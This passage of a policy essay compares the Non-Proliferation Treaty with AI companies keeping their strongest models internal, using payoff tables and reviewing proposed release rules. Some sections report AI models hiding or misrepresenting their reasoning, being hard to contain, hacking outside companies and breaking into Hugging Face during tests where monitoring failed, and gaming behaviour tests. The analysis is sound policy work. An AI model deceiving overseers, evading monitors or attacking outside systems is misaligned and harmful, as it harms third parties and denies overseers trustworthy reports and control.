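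The companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding the methods can only delay an attack. Announcing that weaknesses exist might shorten the delay by encouraging adversaries to look for them, but without an announcement, most organisations would have had no reason to hurry to protect themselves.

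## Restrictions run by those who keep the technology

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold the cryptographic weaknesses they had found, while keeping the details themselves. The argument for restricting access assumes that insiders will be safer than outsiders. An independent regulator could select insiders for their safety, but insiders who run the restriction themselves can choose terms that suit them. It therefore matters who sets the terms and what the insiders give up.

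### Why insiders may want a restriction that protects nobody

In the two-insider example, each insider gained 3 from the technology, the same as when all ten actors developed it. But keeping out competitors usually raises the private benefit. If a rule excludes the other eight actors, the two insiders share all the customers, and each might gain 8. The table shows the payoffs in that case for three levels of h, the harm each development does to each actor. In the earlier examples, h was 1.

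| h | Anyone, with no limit | Insider | Outsider | Anyone, under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 8 − 0.4 = 7.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 8 − 2 = 6 | −2 | 0 |

The insiders do best under the restriction in every row, even when the technology is harmless. The outsiders prefer the restriction to no limit only if h is above 0.375. An insider's support for a restriction is therefore no evidence that the technology is dangerous.

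The larger benefit also gives insiders more reason to resist a ban. Each would lose 6 under a ban when h is 1, compared with 1 in the original example, so each could spend almost 6 lobbying against it and still come out ahead. Insiders also have the most reason to capture their regulator when it decides who may compete with them.

Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the related charge that fear of superintelligence has led to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer companies. Even if the charge is right about concentration, the restriction may still be worth having. At h = 1, the rule leaves only two companies in the industry, but every outsider is still 5 better off than with no rule.

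### A cartel and a bargain

The longest-running access restriction on a dangerous technology is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognizes only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Some scholars see the treaty as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Others see it as a bargain in which the other states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament.

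Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that each view is half of the explanation. Some states want nuclear weapons whatever others do, and only coercion by the superpowers will stop them. But the superpowers have the resources to coerce only a few states, so most must comply willingly.

Suppose 100 states could build the bomb. Ten want it regardless, 40 would give it up in return for civilian technology, and 50 would give it up as long as their neighbours did. Coercing a state takes 4 units of resources, and the two superpowers have 50 units each. Without a bargain, they would have to coerce 50 states, which would take 200 units, twice what they have. If they instead supply civilian technology to the 90 willing states at 0.5 units each, they use 45 units on technology and 40 on coercing the other ten, for a total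 of 85 out of their 100.

Coercion also helps keep willing states in the bargain. If the ten determined states armed themselves, some of their neighbours would no longer be willing to hold back. Hal Brands, a scholar who reviewed the paper, considers it crucial that states trust the great powers to stop their rivals, because this trust lets them hold back without fear of being left behind. The bargain therefore also gives the outsiders protection from one another.

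The superpowers had to act together, partly because neither could have carried the burden alone and partly because each feared that the other would exploit its efforts. If the United States alone punished a state for seeking the bomb, that state could turn to the Soviet Union for protection, and the Soviet Union would gain an ally. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement "collusion" because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

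According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting chosen allies have nuclear weapons. They changed their policies after France became a difficult member of NATO and China quarrelled with Moscow.

### What each side delivered

Most states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their commitment not to acquire them. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. The treaty recognises five of these as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left.

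The five recognised nuclear powers kept their commitments only in part. They supplied civilian technology, and a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow limited those two countries' arsenals. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But none of the five has disarmed, and the agreements have been lapsing. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, describes Russia and China expanding their arsenals while the United States plans to spend $1.7 trillion on its own over 30 years. Russia had suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, and China refused to discuss limits.

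Joint enforcement has weakened too. Russia and China once supported sanctions on Iran and North Korea but now obstruct them, and Russia has bought weapons from both countries for its war in Ukraine. The United States abandoned the international agreement on Iran's nuclear programme in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. These divisions matter partly because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that one insider tries to coerce can find a protector when the insiders compete for allies.

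The Quincy Institute wants the three powers to cooperate again, and it openly appeals to their self-interest by arguing that the system has safeguarded their dominance for decades. Insiders benefit privately both from other states' restraint and from remaining among the few that have the weapon. A self-interested insider will therefore concede only as much as it needs to keep most outsiders willing to go without the weapon. Civilian technology was enough for that, so the outsiders had little means of making the insiders keep their promise to disarm.

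### What the reviewers dispute

Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, present four scholars' responses to the paper. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees about why the superpowers changed their minds, and gives little weight to troublesome allies. In his account, the United States could share nuclear weapons with its allies in the 1950s because Soviet missiles could not yet reach it. Once both superpowers could destroy each other, preventing a war mattered more than strengthening an alliance, and the Soviet Union wanted above all to keep the bomb from West Germany.

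If Nuti is right, the insiders became serious about the restriction when they were no longer protected from the technology themselves. Insiders who feel safe from a technology may be careless about who else gets it, and being exposed to it may make them more responsible than any promise to outsiders would. In both explanations the superpowers act in their own interests, so neither supports trusting insiders to protect outsiders out of goodwill.

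Nuti also objects to sorting states into nuclear and non-nuclear, which leaves out those that stop just short of a weapon. He considers it a plain error that Coe and Vaynman's data list Italy as an early supporter of the treaty that needed no American pressure. His own research found that Italy fought the treaty hard and ratified it only in 1975. One wrong entry does not overturn the theory, but the theory depends on most states having complied willingly, and such errors would inflate their number.

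He also objects to the model's assumption that only superpowers can stop a state from getting the bomb. Israel attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, asks how the superpowers' earlier cooperation fits this account, since they helped found the agency in the 1950s and agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963.

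The insiders also enforced the rules selectively. When the United States could not stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, it persuaded them not to test or announce them. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of Pakistan's programme that the United States would set its objections aside "for the time being" because it had more urgent concerns. Nuti finds the same pattern in the Soviet Union, which did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. An outsider that relies on insiders to restrain its rival is therefore at risk whenever the rival becomes useful to them as an ally.

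Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies. This is hard to prove, because many members may never have wanted the bomb. But a state may have felt no need for one because the regime restrained its neighbours, and comparing members with non-members could miss that effect. The political scientist Julia Macdonald asks what will happen now that the world no longer has two dominant powers. The United States might stop paying for enforcement, and China might not want to share the cost.

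### AI models that only their developers use

States without nuclear weapons signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could bargain over its terms. No such agreement covers AI companies that withhold their strongest models from the public. Each company decides which models to withhold, for how long, and what its own staff may do with them in the meantime.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer thought such models could be released safely. Researchers had found the models hard to contain in tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some people inside the companies wanted to keep future models internal, while others wanted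 to stop training new ones.

The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot judge how representative they are. But the companies' public achievements show that the unreleased models are powerful. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

A company can also use an unreleased model to build a better one, whereas a nuclear warhead does not help its owner design the next. This makes the restriction unusually valuable to the insider. If a private model lets a company do research twice as fast as its rivals, the company gains a month on them for every month it keeps the model to itself.

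### Safeguards inside the companies

Internal use of AI models may be riskier than public use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy research group. Chan said that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the companies had not deployed some internal safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name one.

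The companies' own accounts support part of what he said. OpenAI intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring used on public versions.

Developers sometimes have a good reason to switch safeguards off, because a test of how much damage a model could do is misleading if safeguards make the model refuse the task. These incidents therefore do not prove that the companies' everyday research is equally unprotected. But they show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, so withholding a model is not enough to protect the public. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards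 must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

### The case for holding models back

A company can select and monitor its own staff far more closely than its customers. If one person in a million were destructive, a service with 50 million users would have about 50 such people, while a team of 50 researchers would almost certainly have none. A company may also need time to build safeguards, and in the meantime it can use the model to repair software or study how to control AI.

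The companies do not claim that secrecy is enough. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was responsible for its training and its own use of models. Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

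Delaying a model's release limits only the public, while delaying its training also limits the developer. If OpenAI released models later but kept using them internally as before, the gap between the company and everyone else would widen. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. For a company expected to profit mainly from reaching the next level of AI first, that fear applies to internal research at least as much as to releases.

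### Should the public get a model before it builds its successor?

Amodei, of Anthropic, has proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The period might start at 60 to 90 days and grow much longer. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to add the condition that the public must have had the model for at least 90 days before the company can use it to build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research.

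Patel does not want companies to release models before they are ready. A company could take as long as it needed to add safeguards, and could train the public version to refuse to do advanced AI research. If it never made the model safe enough to release, it could not use the model to build another. Patel reasons that monitoring too weak to catch a customer making a biological weapon is also too weak to catch AI agents sabotaging the next model's training.

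This reasoning is strong when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour but weaker when it comes from the user. A model that faithfully did whatever anyone asked could be fairly safe if only 50 careful researchers used it, and very dangerous if released to the public. Patel's rule would keep such a model out of AI research because of a risk the research did not create. The rule might still be worthwhile as a way to slow a race, but it would need to be justified on that basis.

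Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow unless a rule prevents it. One reason is that progress is speeding up. An internal model three months ahead of the public one is 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, but 100% more capable if it doubles every three months. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't help internal research, such as building safeguards for customers and dealing with legal questions. And companies may fear that releasing powerful models will provoke the public or the government, while private research attracts less attention.

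Brinton estimated the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from a chart in a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index. Brinton admits that the proposed rule would not slow development enough by itself, but thinks it would cost the companies little revenue and let the United States keep its lead over China.

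The proposals have a drawback that a simple waiting period avoids. If a company must release a model before it can continue its research, it has a new reason to declare the model safe too soon. Suppose a company values starting its next project a month earlier at 10 and expects to lose 2 from a hasty release. It will release early even if the expected harm to other people is 50. Someone outside the company would therefore have to decide when a model was ready. Inspectors would also need to see which models the company's researchers were using, or the company could secretly break the rule.

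### Publishing every finding

Customers can use a public model without learning how its developer made it, so the developer keeps much of its lead after a release. Gan's ideal case goes further than a release, with every laboratory publishing all its capability findings at once, which slows them all to the pace set by a common rule.

The three laboratories no longer compete because none can get ahead. They all work from the same published knowledge, so they reach the end of the takeoff period together, and each has a one-third chance of winning the prize however much research it does.

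Publication also changes how each laboratory weighs the danger. When a laboratory relies on its own private findings, extra research brings its finish forward by the full amount, and it counts the third of the industry's hazard that it creates. When all findings are public, its work is only a third of the total, so the same extra research saves a third as much time but adds just as much hazard to the industry. Each month saved therefore brings three times as much danger, which exactly offsets the laboratory's ignoring two-thirds of the harm.

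As a result, a laboratory would accept another month of delay on the same terms as an industry under a common rule. Removing only the contest would not achieve this, because if each laboratory kept its findings private, it would still do about five times as much research as under a common rule.

In practice, openness falls short of this ideal, because even a short delay in publishing gives a company a head start. With Gan's figures, each of three laboratories has a 33% chance of the prize if they all finish together. If one finishes three months before the other two, its chance rises to 38%, and with a six-month lead it rises to 44%. Companies also regain a reason to race when they keep research private. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of his calculation, and he notes that publishing only to domestic laboratories would require some way to keep the findings from other countries.

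Gan's remedy of publishing everything also conflicts with the purpose of an access restriction. His model covers catastrophes caused by the laboratories, but not those caused by others who use the published findings. If the danger grows with the number of actors who have the technology, publishing everything could add more danger than slowing the race removes.

The insiders could instead share their findings only with one another. They would no longer gain by getting ahead of each other, and dangerous knowledge would spread less widely. But a group of companies that pools its research and excludes everyone else is close to a cartel, and it could still race against foreign rivals. Gan also distinguishes publishing capability findings from monitoring how much computing power a company uses for safety work. Monitoring reveals no discoveries and leaves each company's lead in place.

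### Terms under which outsiders gain

A restriction can benefit outsiders even if insiders profit from it. At h = 1, each outsider does better under the restriction than with no limit, but worse than under a ban. To make up the shortfall from the ban for all eight outsiders, each insider would have to give up 8. An insider has only 6, so it would rather accept the ban.

As in the original two-insider example, careful work leaves insiders able to compensate outsiders. Suppose each insider spends 1 on precautions that lower h to 0.2. It can then cover its half of the outsiders' losses with 1.6 in compensation, which leaves it with 8 − 1 − 0.4 − 1.6 = 5. The compensation does not have to be money. The non-proliferation treaty used civilian nuclear technology, and AI companies could provide cheap access to safe versions of their models or help hospitals repair their software.

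An insider might promise to take precautions and then skip them to save money. Skipping them would save it 1 and cause it only 0.8 of extra harm, so it would gain 0.2. If getting caught meant losing its place and a payoff of 5, even a 4% chance of detection would remove its incentive to cheat. The large private benefit that makes insiders want a restriction also gives a regulator something to take away. But the threat must be believable. Nobody can expel the United States or Russia from the nuclear powers, and a government that relied on an AI company for its defence might hesitate to shut down the company's research.

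Inspections must also cover the actors that keep the technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrates on states that have given up nuclear weapons and has little authority over the arsenals of those that kept them. Its inspections can show that states without nuclear weapons are complying, but not that the states with them are safe. For AI, inspectors may lack anything definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can confirm or refute, and that a model may have learned to game the tests of its behaviour. Checking which model a company used for its research, or how much computing power it used, should be easier than checking whether a model is safe, so rules about these may be a better starting point than a general duty to be careful.

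Insiders may not welcome outside control. In experiments by Gross and colleagues, richer members were less willing than poorer ones to let an outsider decide for the group. But an insider that accepts independent inspection and limits that set back its own work gives outsiders better evidence of its motives than one that only warns about the danger. Amodei's proposed waiting period would partly meet this standard, since it would restrict Anthropic's own research. But it would also restrict Anthropic's rivals, so a company with a lead might give up little of it.

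Finally, the restriction needs an end date or a review that insiders do not control. Suppose safety research lowered h from 1 to 0.2 for everyone, including anyone who entered the market later. With no compensation, an outsider would get −0.4 under the restriction and 1 without it, so it would want the restriction to end. An insider's payoff would fall from 7.6 to 1 if the restriction ended, so it would have a strong incentive to claim that the technology was still too dangerous to share.

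The non-proliferation treaty originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so those without nuclear weapons could no longer demand faster disarmament in exchange for renewing it. Members still hold regular review conferences, but these work by consensus, and in 2022 Russia blocked agreement on a conclusion.

If the restriction has a fixed end date, the insiders need the outsiders' consent to continue it. If h is still 1 on that date, each outsider would lose 5 and each insider 13 if the restriction collapsed. Both have reason to renew it, but the insiders have more to lose, so the outsiders can ask for better terms. The bargaining could fail, however, which would leave everyone at −7. If nobody can recall the technology once it is public, it would be safer to transfer the decision to an independent body on the end date than to release the technology automatically.
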